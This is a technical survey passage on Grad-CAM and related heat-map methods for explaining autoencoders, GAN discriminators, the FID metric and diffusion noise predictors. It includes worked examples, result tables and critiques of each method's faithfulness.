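Liu and colleagues report better results than the competing methods on most of the objects. The ROC area makes the maps look more precise than they are, because most defects are small. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels out of 10,000, and a map marks 90 of them along with 5 percent of the normal pixels. The map finds most of the defect, but it also marks 495 normal pixels, so the overlap is only 90/595, or 0.15. On screws and leather, the maps had the highest ROC area but a much lower overlap than the best competitor.

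Liu and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the paper that introduced the dataset, so the comparison is not controlled. It also tests only localisation, which may be all a factory inspector needs, but it does not show that the latent code depends on the highlighted regions.

### Training the maps to separate

Liu and colleagues also used the maps during training. They wanted a disentangled code, in which each coordinate tracks a single property of the picture, and they added a penalty for overlap between the maps of two coordinates:

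L_AD = 2 · Σ min(M_1, M_2) / Σ (M_1 + M_2),

where both sums run over all cells. The penalty is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if no cell is bright in both. They tested it on dSprites, a set of 737,280 small black-and-white pictures of simple shapes. Adding the penalty to an existing method, FactorVAE, raised the best disentanglement score from about 0.82 to about 0.90, with a similar reconstruction error.

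The score does improve, but the reason is less clear. A shape's size and position are separate properties that affect the same pixels, so good coordinates for them need not have separate maps. Because of the ReLU, the penalty can also miss redundant coordinates. If one coordinate were the negative of another, it would add no information, but their maps would never overlap, so the penalty would be zero. FactorVAE discourages this by training the coordinates to be statistically independent. The penalty might do harm in an autoencoder trained without that constraint.

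### A concept as the target

A coordinate found by training need not correspond to anything with a name. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, let the user choose a concept such as "smiling". They averaged the latent codes of pictures that have the attribute, subtracted the average for pictures that do not, and called the difference the concept vector z_c. The target score for a picture with code z is the dot product

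S = z_c · z.

For example, if the average code is (1.0, 0.2) for smiling faces and (0.2, 0.4) for the others, the concept vector is (0.8, −0.2). A picture with the code (1.5, −0.5) then scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate changes both the vector and the code, so the score is still 1.3. The concept score therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign of a coordinate, and a higher score means that the code lies further in the direction of smiling faces.

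Brocki and Chung differentiated this score with respect to the pixels instead of the feature maps. The same score would work with Grad-CAM. Since Grad-CAM is linear in the score before the ReLU, the concept's map would be the sum of the coordinates' maps, each multiplied by that coordinate's entry in the concept vector.

An autoencoder with 400 latent coordinates was trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The averages for each attribute were computed using 2,000 pictures. The maps highlighted eyebrows and hats clearly. For "smiling", guided backpropagation marked the mouth and chin. Rectified gradient, a stricter method that passes a derivative on only where its product with the unit's value exceeds a threshold, marked the teeth and cheeks.

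The disagreement about the smile shows how much the maps depend on the backward rule. Guided backpropagation is a poor choice for comparing concepts, because in a classifier its maps barely change with the class. Brocki and Chung illustrate each attribute with pictures that scored highly for it, and a picture with a prominent hat would probably produce a map with a prominent hat whichever concept was being mapped. A better test would be to make maps for "smiling" and "wearing a hat" on the same photograph.

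Brocki and Chung ran one test with a known answer. They inserted artificial squares into 10,000 pictures, retrained the autoencoder, and used the presence of a square as the concept. The map highlighted blue squares but missed black ones. The concept score separated pictures with and without squares for both colors, so they blamed the gradient calculation. The map probably missed black squares because both of their backward rules require the product of a value and its derivative to be positive, which is impossible for a black pixel with a value of zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline similarly misses black pixels.

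A concept vector can also mix attributes that tend to occur together. Brocki and Chung cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between wearing lipstick and wearing heavy make-up. A map for "lipstick" could therefore highlight the eyes, and the error would be in the choice of score rather than in the map.

### The discriminator's score

A discriminator is closer to the classifiers for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM. *Improving GAN Equilibrium by Raising Spatial Awareness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the discriminator of StyleGAN2, then one of the best image generators. The paper used gradients of the discriminator's output, which is higher for more realistic pictures.

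At layers with 64 by 64 or 32 by 32 feature maps, the heat maps showed edges and other local structure. At deeper layers they highlighted larger parts, such as a cat's face, and a 4 by 4 map had a single peak. The maps highlighted objects even though the discriminator had been trained with only the labels "real" and "generated".

Wang and colleagues see this as one reason why the discriminator usually beats the generator during training. In their view, the discriminator can concentrate on the regions that the generator renders badly, while the generator has no information about which regions matter. Their maps are weak evidence for this, because a map of the "real" score shows what made the picture look real. A badly rendered ear that lowered the score should be missing from it.

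Differentiating the negative of the score should show the flaws. Wang and colleagues report that this gave almost the same maps as the score itself, and conclude that the same areas contribute to the decision in either direction. Wang, Bhagat and colleagues (2023) repeat the observation in an extended version of the work, *Spatial Steerability of GANs via Self-Supervision from Discriminator*.

This result is impossible under the standard formula, which both papers describe. As with maps of evidence against a class, negating the score reverses the sign of every cell before the ReLU. For example, if the cells are 3 on a cat's face and −2 on a distorted ear, negating the score changes them to −3 and 2.

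| | Face | Ear |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU, ordinary score | 3 | −2 |
| Finished map, ordinary score | 3 | 0 |
| Before the ReLU, negated score | −3 | 2 |
| Finished map, negated score | 0 | 2 |

No cell can be bright in both finished maps. Using the absolute values or squares of the derivatives would give the same map in both directions, so the maps may come from software that does this. Such a map can show where the discriminator is sensitive but not which regions are convincing and which are flawed.

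Wang and colleagues also report that the maps stayed on the same regions when the researchers added noise to a real picture, when a poorly trained generator supplied distorted pictures, and from early in training to the end. This stability is useful in a training signal, but it is a little suspicious in an explanation of the discriminator's decisions, because a generator makes very different mistakes early and late in training. A map that simply marked the most prominent object would be just as stable. A randomisation test would help to show whether these maps do only that.

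### Training the generator to match

Wang and colleagues then gave the generator its own heat map. For every picture, software places smooth bright spots at random positions on three blank grids: one spot on a 4 by 4 grid, two on an 8 by 8 grid and four on a 16 by 16 grid. An added layer, which they call the spatial encoding layer, uses these grids to adjust the generator's feature maps. At this point the spots have no meaning, and the generator's pictures might not depend on them.

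A second change gives them a meaning. The discriminator scores the generated picture, Grad-CAM makes a map of that score, and the generator's training reduces the difference between this map and the grid of spots:

L_align = ‖ GradCAM_D[G(H, z)] − H ‖₁.

H is the grid of spots, z is the usual list of random numbers, G(H, z) is the generated picture, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between cells. The generator can presumably reduce this loss most easily by drawing the cat's face where the spot is, because the discriminator's map will then be bright there. Only the generator's weights change in this step. Differences below 0.25 do not count, since a round spot can never match a real map exactly.

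The usual measure of success is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between the statistics of real and generated pictures, where lower is better. Wang and colleagues trained on the photograph collections LSUN Cat and LSUN Church, and on FFHQ, which has 70,000 photographs of faces.

| FID | Faces (FFHQ) | Cats | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 3.66 | 8.36 | 3.73 |
| With the spatial encoding layer | 3.39 | 7.82 | 3.55 |
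| With the layer and the matching loss | 2.96 | 6.81 | 3.11 |

The distance fell by 17 to 19 percent in total, and the matching loss accounts for 61 to 71 percent of that. Training took about 30 percent longer. Two tests showed that the position of the bright spots on the grid matters. Replacing the spots with random noise hardly helped, with an FID of 8.31 on cats, and feeding the grids to the generator as a plain list of numbers made it slightly worse than the original StyleGAN2.

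The gap between the two networks also narrowed, falling from 1.62 to 0.73 on faces. Wang and colleagues measured it as the discriminator's lowest score for a real picture minus its highest score for a generated one, averaged over many small samples. The result fits their theory that the generator had lacked information about where to focus. It does not directly prove it, because the matching loss also gives the generator an extra training signal, and a different signal might have helped as much.

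After training, a user can move the spots by hand. Moving the single spot on the coarsest grid moves the whole cat, and moving a spot on the finest grid can turn its ears while leaving the whiskers alone. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their 2023 extension, using pictures of bedrooms with one spot per object. They moved a spot, located the object in the old and new pictures with a separate segmentation network, and calculated how far the object had moved in the intended direction. If p is the movement of the spot and q that of the object, the measure is

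p · q / |p|²,

and its ideal value is 1. If a spot moves 10 pixels to the right and the bed moves 7 pixels to the right and 3 down, the result is 0.7. Averaged over 50,000 pictures, the original design scored 0.32. Separate spots for separate objects raised this to 0.41, a new encoding layer with its own appearance code for each spot raised it to 0.62, and a matching loss adapted to several objects brought it to 0.69. Most of the control thus came from the way the generator received the spots, and the discriminator's map made a smaller contribution.

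Two other generative adversarial networks use attention maps that are easy to mistake for Grad-CAM maps. U-GAT-IT, which translates pictures from one style to another, trains an auxiliary classifier and uses its learned weights to produce the maps, much as CAM does. SPA-GAN computes a map directly from the values of the discriminator's feature maps and passes it to the generator. Neither network differentiates a score to produce its maps, so the maps do not show what raised a particular output.

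### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID has itself served as a target score. To compute it, software passes a large set of real pictures and an equally large set of generated ones, usually 50,000 each, through the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3. The last convolutional stage of this network produces 2,048 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells, which global average pooling reduces to a list of 2,048 numbers per picture. FID treats each set of lists as a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions and measures the distance between the two curves:

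FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ ).

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average lists for real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which record how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real pictures, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 in generated ones, the distance is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 3)² = 2.

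FID agrees reasonably well with people's judgement of how realistic pictures look, but its value depends on technical details. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) measured an FID of 11.65 for a StyleGAN2 face generator with 5,000 pictures in each set, and 5.30 for the same generator with 50,000. Switching to a copy of Inception-V3 from a different software library lowered the FID from 5.30 to 3.69. That difference is more than twice the improvement from 3.66 to 2.96 that Wang and colleagues achieved, so FID figures are comparable only within a single test setup.

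### One picture among 50,000

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a generated picture FID is most sensitive to. Grad-CAM explains one picture at a time, whereas FID describes two large sets. They therefore computed the statistics of 49,999 generated pictures in advance, added the picture of interest, and differentiated the resulting distance. If f is the new picture's list of features and N = 50,000, the updated average is

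μ_g′ = ((N − 1)/N) · μ_g + f/N,

and a similar formula updates the covariance. Everything except f stays fixed, so the distance becomes a function of a single picture. The derivatives are tiny, because one picture in 50,000 hardly moves the average, but rescaling the map hides this.

They also changed the weights, averaging the squares of the derivatives instead of the derivatives themselves:

α_k = (1/64) Σ_ij ( ∂FID/∂A_k(i, j) )².

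The map is Σ_k α_k A_k, without a ReLU. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues left out the ReLU to show both the effects that increase the distance and those that reduce it. Squaring the weights already does this. The squared weights and the feature maps of Inception-V3 are never negative, so a ReLU would change nothing.

Suppose the derivative of FID is 0.3 for a feature map that responds to seat belts and −0.1 for one that responds to faces. If these derivatives were used as weights, as in standard Grad-CAM, the face would disappear from the heat map. Squaring them gives weights of 0.09 and 0.01, so the face remains, but it counts for a ninth as much as the seat belt even though its derivative is a third as large in magnitude. Squaring therefore keeps features with positive and negative derivatives but exaggerates the strongest ones. It also removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a bright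 region lowered or raised FID.

Because the features are plain averages over the cells, the objection that Grad-CAM blurs different derivatives into one weight does not apply here.

### Seat belts instead of faces

On generated faces, the brightest regions were usually outside the face, on seat belts, suits, bow ties and academic caps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared each map with the ImageNet class that Inception-V3 rated most likely for the picture. They had not used this class to make the map, but the bright region usually covered the place where an object of that class would be. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception-V3 had to classify the picture by something else in it. An average over 50,000 generated pictures also emphasised areas outside the face. On pictures of cats, the maps were much better centred on the animal because ImageNet has several cat categories,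 though background objects such as washbasins also lit up.

They checked the maps by adding random noise either to the more important half of each picture, according to the map, or to the other half. Noise in the important half increased FID more. This is a proper test of faithfulness because it measures the effect on FID, whose gradient was used to make the maps. Because the test compares only halves of pictures, it supports the general pattern but provides little evidence about fine detail. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps of the class probabilities highlighted similar regions, as expected, because only one linear layer separates the 2,048 features from the class scores.

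### A better distance without better pictures

The maps suggested that a generator could improve its FID by matching the seat belts in the real pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without changing the generator. They counted how many real pictures Inception-V3 assigned to each class, then selected generated pictures until the counts matched. If Inception-V3 classified 800 real pictures as "seat belt", they kept 800 generated pictures from that class and discarded the rest. This reduced FID by 8 to 11 percent on five datasets.

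They then generated 250,000 pictures, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible. They drew a new set of 50,000 using the weights as probabilities. As a control, they replaced Inception-V3 with CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet classes, and computed the distance from CLIP's features.

| Pictures | FID, random selection | FID, matched classes | FID, optimised weights | Change in the CLIP-based distance, optimised weights |
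|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −4.9% |

The selected pictures looked no better, although a fall of 66 percent, as on faces, would normally count as a breakthrough. Pictures with the highest and lowest weights had visible faults in roughly equal proportions, so the method had not simply thrown out the bad ones. The CLIP-based distance improved only slightly, which also suggests that picture quality had not improved much.

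The heat maps suggested a weakness in FID, and this follow-up experiment confirmed it without them. The experiment is stronger evidence than the maps, but suggesting weaknesses to test is a good use for them. When the researchers matched the few most likely classes of each picture instead of only the top one, FID fell steeply. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

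The weakness also matters when nobody deliberately exploits it. Projected FastGAN, a generative adversarial network whose discriminator uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, reached an FID similar to StyleGAN2's on faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sauer and colleagues in which people found Projected FastGAN's faces lower in quality and less varied. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the two networks at similar FIDs, Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and the CLIP-based distance clearly favoured StyleGAN2. They suspect that information about ImageNet classes passed from the discriminator to the generator, which then reproduced the details that improve FID.

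Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following the progress of a single training run, and warn mainly against using it to compare very different networks. The comparison by Wang and colleagues falls between these cases, since they tested two versions of StyleGAN2 with the same training settings. Their discriminator did not start from an ImageNet classifier, so the fault found in Projected FastGAN probably does not apply. But the 17 to 19 percent fall in FID is not much larger than what class matching alone can produce. In the supplement to the conference version of their paper, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) also report that recall, a measure of how much of the variety of real pictures the generator covers, rose from 30.71 to 37.78 percent on cats. Recall usually relies on features from an ImageNet classifier too, so a CLIP-based distance would be a more independent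 check.

### Looking inside the generator

None of these maps explains why a generated bedroom has a window on the left. The latent-code maps cover only the encoder. The discriminator's map shows what affected its judgement of the finished picture, and the FID map shows what affected a comparison made by Inception-V3. The same methods would also produce maps for a photograph of a real bedroom, which no generator made.

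Wang and colleagues chose not to apply Grad-CAM to the generator because the generator has no classification score and a separate classifier would add its own biases. They could have used the discriminator instead. Its score depends on the finished picture, which depends on the generator's feature maps, so a backward pass can run from the score through the discriminator into the generator. The map would show which of the generator's cells raised the "real" score. But the map would depend on both networks, so a change in the discriminator could change it even if the generator drew the same picture.

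Instead, they averaged the generator's feature maps at each layer. The averages looked scattered for the ordinary StyleGAN2 and concentrated on meaningful regions for their own version, most clearly at a resolution of 32 by 32. This kind of average has no target score, so it shows where the feature values are high but not how they affect the output. Their generator also receives bright spots as an input that directly adjusts its feature maps, so some trace of those spots probably remains in the averages.

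GAN Dissection, introduced by Bau and colleagues in 2018, finds feature maps in the generator whose high values coincide with a kind of object, such as trees, then switches them off and generates the picture again. If the trees disappear and the rest of the scene stays the same, the generator needed those feature maps to draw trees. This test doesn't depend on a discriminator's output. Wang and colleagues provided the same kind of evidence when they moved a bright spot, since they changed something inside the generator or at its input and measured the effect on the picture.

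Switching off feature maps one group at a time takes many runs and may miss combinations that nobody thinks to test. Gradients could help users choose which maps to test. A user could take the average brightness of the window region as the target score, differentiate it with respect to the generator's feature maps, and switch off the maps with the largest derivatives first. The user would treat the gradient result only as a possible explanation and check it against the altered picture.

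## Grad-CAM on the noise predictor of a diffusion model, 2024 to 2026

At each step, the noise predictor of a diffusion model outputs a grid of values instead of a score. *Explaining generative diffusion models via visual analysis for interpretable decision-making process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) introduced DF-CAM, which adds up all the values in this grid and applies Grad-CAM to the total. The total is easy to differentiate, but it leaves out much of what the noise predictor does.

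### Adding up the predicted noise

Park and colleagues used a pretrained text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the picture. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four values each. The noise predictor therefore outputs 16,384 values at every step. If ε_n is the nth of them, the target score is

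y = Σ_n ε_n.

The rest is ordinary Grad-CAM: the weights α_k come from the derivatives of y at a chosen layer. Park and colleagues generated each picture in 30 steps and made maps for several of those steps. They do not name the layer, which makes the published maps harder to interpret.

For the prompt "an astronaut riding a horse", the maps marked the horse's head and tail in early steps and the saddle when, in their interpretation, the model was working on "riding". They concluded that the noise predictor concentrates on different concepts at different steps. To check this, they computed relevance scores, which estimate how strongly each word of the prompt is tied to the picture, and chose steps where these scores changed sharply. In their example, the highlighted area moved from the astronaut to the horse as the scores changed.

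This is weak evidence because it rests on a few chosen steps and the target score isn't specific to any word in the prompt. DF-CAM produces only one map per layer at each step, so there are no separate maps for "horse" and "astronaut" to compare. If the map highlights a saddle in red, any link to the word "riding" is the reader's interpretation.

### What the total leaves out

Before the final ReLU, a DF-CAM map is the sum of 16,384 maps, one for each output value, because Grad-CAM is linear in the target score up to that step. These maps can cancel. If strengthening a feature map raises one output value by 5 and lowers another by 5, the total does not change, so the feature map gets a weight of zero despite its large effect on the picture. Cancellation is probably common, because drawing an edge means pushing the values on its two sides in opposite directions.

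The sign of the total is also hard to interpret. From the noisy picture and the predicted noise, one can calculate the clean picture that the model currently expects:

predicted clean picture = (noisy picture − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a,

where a is close to 0 when the picture is almost pure noise and close to 1 when it is almost clean. More predicted noise means lower values in the clean picture. In a model that works directly on pixels, a DF-CAM map would thus show the cells that made the picture darker. If someone used the sum of the predicted clean picture as the target instead, every weight would change sign, and the map would show only cells that the ReLU had removed before. In a compressed picture, high and low values do not even correspond to light and dark in a simple way.

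The problem is clearest just before the last layer. Stable Diffusion's noise predictor ends in a 3 by 3 convolution, which computes each output value as

ε_o(p) = b_o + Σ_k Σ_d W_ok(d) · A_k(p + d),

where p is a position, o is one of the four output channels, d runs over the nine places in the window, W_ok are the learned weights and b_o is a constant. Away from the borders, every cell of feature map k meets each of these weights exactly once as the window moves over the grid. The derivative of the total is therefore

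∂y/∂A_k(i, j) = Σ_o Σ_d W_ok(d).

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the picture, the prompt or the step. The derivatives differ for cells at the border, because fewer weights apply there, but these are fixed too. Each α_k is therefore the same for a picture of an astronaut on Mars as for one of a cat playing football. The heat maps still differ because the feature maps do, but the gradient adds no information about the particular picture.

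A fixed weight can be sensible, as in class activation mapping, but DF-CAM's could miss a feature map that matters. Suppose a window has 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight places around it. It responds to differences between a cell and its neighbours, so its feature map could determine the sharp edges in the output. But because the window's nine numbers add up to zero, DF-CAM gives this feature map almost no importance, and the little that remains comes from the borders.

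At earlier layers, the derivatives do vary between pictures, because nonlinear functions, normalisation and attention lie between those layers and the output. DF-CAM may therefore be more informative there, though opposite effects still cancel out.

### The same target in a blood-flow network

Summing the output makes more sense when the total has a meaning. Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, summed the output of a U-shaped network that is not a diffusion model. The network takes a 36 by 36 grid of blood speeds inside a bulge in a brain artery and predicts a grid of the same size for wall shear stress, the friction of the blood against the vessel wall. The target score is the sum of the predicted stresses. Dividing it by the number of cells would give the average stress, which a doctor or engineer might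 want to explain.

Even here, the total measures only how much stress there is, so a feature map that moved a patch of high stress from one side of the vessel to the other would get a weight of zero. The network also ends in a 1 by 1 convolution with a single output channel. At the layer just before this convolution, the Grad-CAM map without its ReLU would be the predicted stress grid minus a constant, which repeats the output instead of explaining it.

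Alishiri and Arzani avoided this by taking the maps from the descending side of the network, at four stages with grids from 18 by 18 down to 2 by 2 cells. The map from the first stage highlighted sharp changes in blood speed, especially at the lower right. They regard this as qualitative agreement with occlusion and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching parts of the input on and off. Both methods had given the lower right quarter of the input the highest importance.

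The agreement is encouraging but limited. The other two methods measured how much the prediction error changed when parts of the input were missing, while Grad-CAM used the predicted total. Early layers also tend to respond to edges, so a map of sharp changes in speed might look much the same without the trained weights. And the predicted stresses cover a section of wall at the lower right of the plane, so a network that predicts them well would rely on the lower-right quarter anyway.

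### Masks instead of gradients

Park and colleagues also developed DF-RISE, a variant of the random-mask method RISE. It covers random parts of the noisy picture at a given step, runs the noise predictor on the result, and compares the output with the output for the uncovered picture. Positions that are visible when the two outputs agree get high values. The map is

S(p) = Σ_n M_n(p) · s(masked output, original output),

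where M_n is 1 at positions that mask n leaves visible and 0 elsewhere. Software then rescales S to run from 0 to 1. To make the masks, they draw a random value for every position and apply a threshold, so that the visible positions are scattered over the whole grid.

For the comparison s they use only one of the three parts of the structural similarity index, which otherwise also compares brightness and contrast:

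s(u, v) = (σ_uv + C) / (σ_u σ_v + C).

Here σ_uv is the covariance of the two outputs, σ_u and σ_v are their standard deviations, and C is a small constant. Without C, s is the ordinary correlation coefficient. If a mask halved every predicted value, s would stay at about 1.

DF-RISE avoids the cancellation in DF-CAM because it compares the pattern of the output and not just its total, but its masks cause a different problem. In the first step the picture is almost pure noise, and a good noise predictor returns nearly what it receives. For a network that returned its input exactly, the correlation would be highest when a mask left the largest random values visible. The map would then mark those values, which come from the starting noise and have nothing to do with a horse. Rescaling would make even small differences look important. A real noise predictor does more than copy its input, but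 maps from the earliest steps still need checking for this effect.

### Deletion and insertion with a distance

Park and colleagues evaluated both methods with deletion and insertion tests on pictures for 1,000 captions from a standard test set. They compared the methods with a random removal order and with LIME, which divides a picture into segments, covers random combinations of the segments and fits a simple linear model to the results.

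The arrows in their paper's table mark a high deletion score and a low insertion score as better, but the caption gives the opposite. If the caption is correct, LIME is the best method on both tests.

The arrows must be right, because the score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the altered and original pictures. Removing important pixels should make the distance rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve, and restoring them first should make it fall quickly, giving a small area. The caption gives the usual rule for a classifier's probability, which moves in the opposite direction.

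| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DF-RISE | 0.8042 | 0.5933 |
| DF-CAM | 0.7012 | 0.5532 |
| Random order | 0.6553 | 0.6411 |
| LIME | 0.5947 | 0.6925 |

DF-RISE did best on the deletion test and DF-CAM on the insertion test, and both methods beat the random order on both tests. LIME did worse than the random order on both, so beating LIME is weak evidence here that a method works.

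The random order also gives a rough estimate of the measurement error. Removing a random 30 percent of the pixels leaves the same kind of picture as restoring a random 70 percent, so the two areas should be equal if both tests use the same filling. They differ by 0.014. DF-CAM's advantages over the random order, 0.046 and 0.088, are several times larger than this difference, so they are probably not due to chance.

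The meaning of the advantage is less clear. The description suggests that Park and colleagues removed pixels from the picture and compared the result with the original, without running the noise predictor again. In that case, the test measures how much the pixels affect Inception-V3, the classifier used to compute FID. A map of the most prominent object might score well even if it were unrelated to how the model generated the picture. A stricter test would alter the feature maps or the noisy picture at the step being explained, then measure the change in y for DF-CAM or in the pattern of the predicted noise for DF-RISE.

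The tests of DF-RISE's design also gave puzzling results. When Park and colleagues replaced the structural comparison with cosine similarity, the deletion score fell from 0.8042 to 0.6166, while the insertion score improved slightly, from 0.5933 to 0.5850. Cosine similarity differs from the correlation coefficient only by not subtracting the averages, and the average of predicted noise is usually close to zero, so the two should give almost the same map when computed over the whole grid. The gap may come from calculating the structural comparison in small windows, as software for the index often does. With RISE's original masks, the scores were 0.6553 and 0.6397, almost identical to those of the random order.

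### Structure before detail

Park and colleagues concluded from the DF-RISE maps that diffusion models build the structure of a picture first and fill in the detail later. In early steps, the maps highlighted a horse's head, a bear's head or the handlebars of a bicycle. In later steps, the highlighted area spread to the rest of the object and the background. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, each with four maps chosen from the 30 steps.

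The conclusion is plausible even if the maps are not faithful. Noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes, so a noise predictor can recover the shapes first, and Park and colleagues cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion from the signal-to-noise ratio. The maps add a narrower claim, that the model starts with the most meaningful part, such as the head. This is harder to accept, because a map that spreads from the head to the body need not mean that the model drew the head first. The predicted clean picture at each step, whose formula is part of the sampling method they used, would show directly whether the head appears before the legs.

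They also changed the timing of the steps, and this intervention is better evidence than a heat map. The model was trained on 1,000 noise levels and used 30 of them to make a picture. In one version they put most of the 30 steps at high noise levels, between about 999 and 700, and in another at low levels, between about 200 and 0. The pictures kept their main layout but differed in details and in some concepts. For 50 prompts, they also measured how strongly the picture was tied to the subject, relation and object in phrases such as "car moving down the street".

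| Steps concentrated on | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular stage | 21.61 | 2.99 | 17.61 |
| High noise (early) | 19.98 | 3.04 | 18.51 |
| Low noise (late) | 21.30 | 2.40 | 17.98 |

The differences are small and do not follow a simple order from structure to detail. Taking more steps at one stage means taking larger steps at the other, so a change in the picture may come from the stage with the larger steps.

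Yadeta's master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), compared pictures made with only the early or only the late part of the process. For "a woman with an umbrella on a city street", the early part gave a coarse outline of the woman and the umbrella. The late part gave detail in the buildings and lighting, but the scene did not hold together. The thesis shows this for only three prompts, but it supports the general order without relying on DF-RISE.

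### Targets for a region, an object or a class

A researcher could use part of the output as the target instead of the total. For example, to explain how the noise predictor treats a dog in the left half of the picture, they could add up only the predicted values inside a box around the dog. At an early or middle layer, the map would show which cells raised that sum, including cells outside the box that affect it through attention.

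Just before the final convolution, however, ordinary Grad-CAM would discard the choice of box. The derivative is zero for cells well outside the box and constant for cells well inside it, so averaging over the whole grid gives each feature map its old fixed weight times the share of the grid that the box covers. That share is the same for every feature map and disappears when software rescales the heat map. A box around the dog and a box around the cat would produce the same heat map, as long as neither touches the border. HiResCAM keeps the derivative of each cell, so it would confine the heat map to the box and its immediate surroundings.

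A box also leaves the cancellation inside it untouched. To avoid that, the researcher can give each output value its own sign and weight. One way to do this for a dog is to run the noise predictor with and without the word "dog" in the prompt, keep everything else fixed, and call the difference between the two outputs v. The target is then

y = Σ_n v_n · ε_n,

with v held constant. It measures how far the prediction goes in the direction in which the word pushes it, much as a concept vector does in an autoencoder. If two output values are 0.5 and −0.2 with the word and 0.1 and 0.1 without it, v is (0.4, −0.3). The feature map that raises the first value by 5 and lowers the second by 5 now has an effect of 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5 instead of zero. A second direction for "cat" would make it possible to test whether the maps separate the two animals. The word may change more than the dog, though,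 so v can include the rug and the lighting.

Another option is to calculate the predicted clean picture, give it to a classifier such as VGG-16 and differentiate the "boxer" score back into the noise predictor. The sign and meaning of this target are clear, since a red cell helped to raise VGG-16's "boxer" score for the predicted picture. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives by −√((1 − a)/a). The size of this factor is about 10 when a is 0.01 and about 0.1 when a is 0.99, so maps without their original scale can't show which step mattered more. The predicted pictures of early steps are also blurred and unlike the classifier's training photographs, so a strange map could reflect a fault in either network.

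### The match between picture and prompt

Yadeta's DiffuSAGE, a method for Stable Diffusion 1.5, uses a score of this last kind as its target, the similarity that CLIP assigns to the picture and the prompt. It applies integrated gradients to the numbers that represent each word, moving in 25 stages from a blank input to the actual word, and combines the results over 100 denoising steps. A step gets more weight if stopping there would lower the similarity a lot.

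For the prompt "a man drinking coffee", "drinking" mattered mainly in the early steps, while "coffee" had the strongest influence over most of the process. The method removes words such as "a" and "on" from the prompt before encoding it, which partly explains their negligible scores. Yadeta also presents these scores as a success.

To show where a word had its effect, DiffuSAGE multiplies two maps at each step and adds up the products:

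R_i = Σ_t w_t · C_i,t · |∂F/∂z_t|.

C_i,t is the cross-attention map of word i, which shows how much weight each image position gives that word. F is the CLIP similarity, z_t is the compressed picture at step t, and w_t is the importance of the step. In the algorithm, the gradient is the same for every word, so the difference between the maps for "horse" and "astronaut" comes entirely from cross-attention. The gradient brightens places where a change would affect the match with the whole prompt. The absolute value removes the sign, so a bright region may have improved or worsened the match.

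According to the abstract, DiffuSAGE improved the insertion score by 12.4 percent and the deletion score by 9.1 percent compared with DF-RISE and DF-CAM. Yadeta treats high insertion and low deletion scores as better, which is correct for a similarity measure but backwards for FID, so the percentages cannot be combined with the DF-CAM table. If the tests also measured CLIP similarity, they favoured DiffuSAGE, the only one of the three methods that uses CLIP similarity to make its maps.

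### Finding and repairing flaws

Heat maps for generated pictures can be useful without explaining anything about the noise predictor. In *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate VGG-16 to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. They applied Grad-CAM to its score for "fake" and called the results flaw activation maps. This score is suitable for finding flaws because a distorted ear that makes a face look fake should raise it. The classifier may also detect faint patterns that no person would call a flaw, in which case the map marks those.

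After an ordinary first phase of training, Lee and colleagues used the maps to train the diffusion model in two ways. They averaged the maps of a whole batch of pictures into a single map M and added a small multiple of it to the random noise in the training pictures:

new noise = noise + λ · M.

They also used M to strengthen the corresponding positions in the model's attention layers. The finished model generates pictures without any map.

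| Model and training pictures | FID, ordinary training | FID, with flaw maps |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM, faces | 8.985 | 8.369 |
| Improved DDPM, faces | 10.793 | 9.843 |
| U-ViT, faces | 4.303 | 3.958 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | 9.269 | 8.116 |
| DDPM, flowers | 27.045 | 19.669 |
| DDPM, churches | 9.416 | 9.093 |
| Stable Diffusion, captioned photographs | 25.571 | 24.633 |

(DDPM is an early diffusion model from 2020, and U-ViT uses a transformer as its noise predictor. For the latent diffusion model and Stable Diffusion, only the attention layers received the map.)

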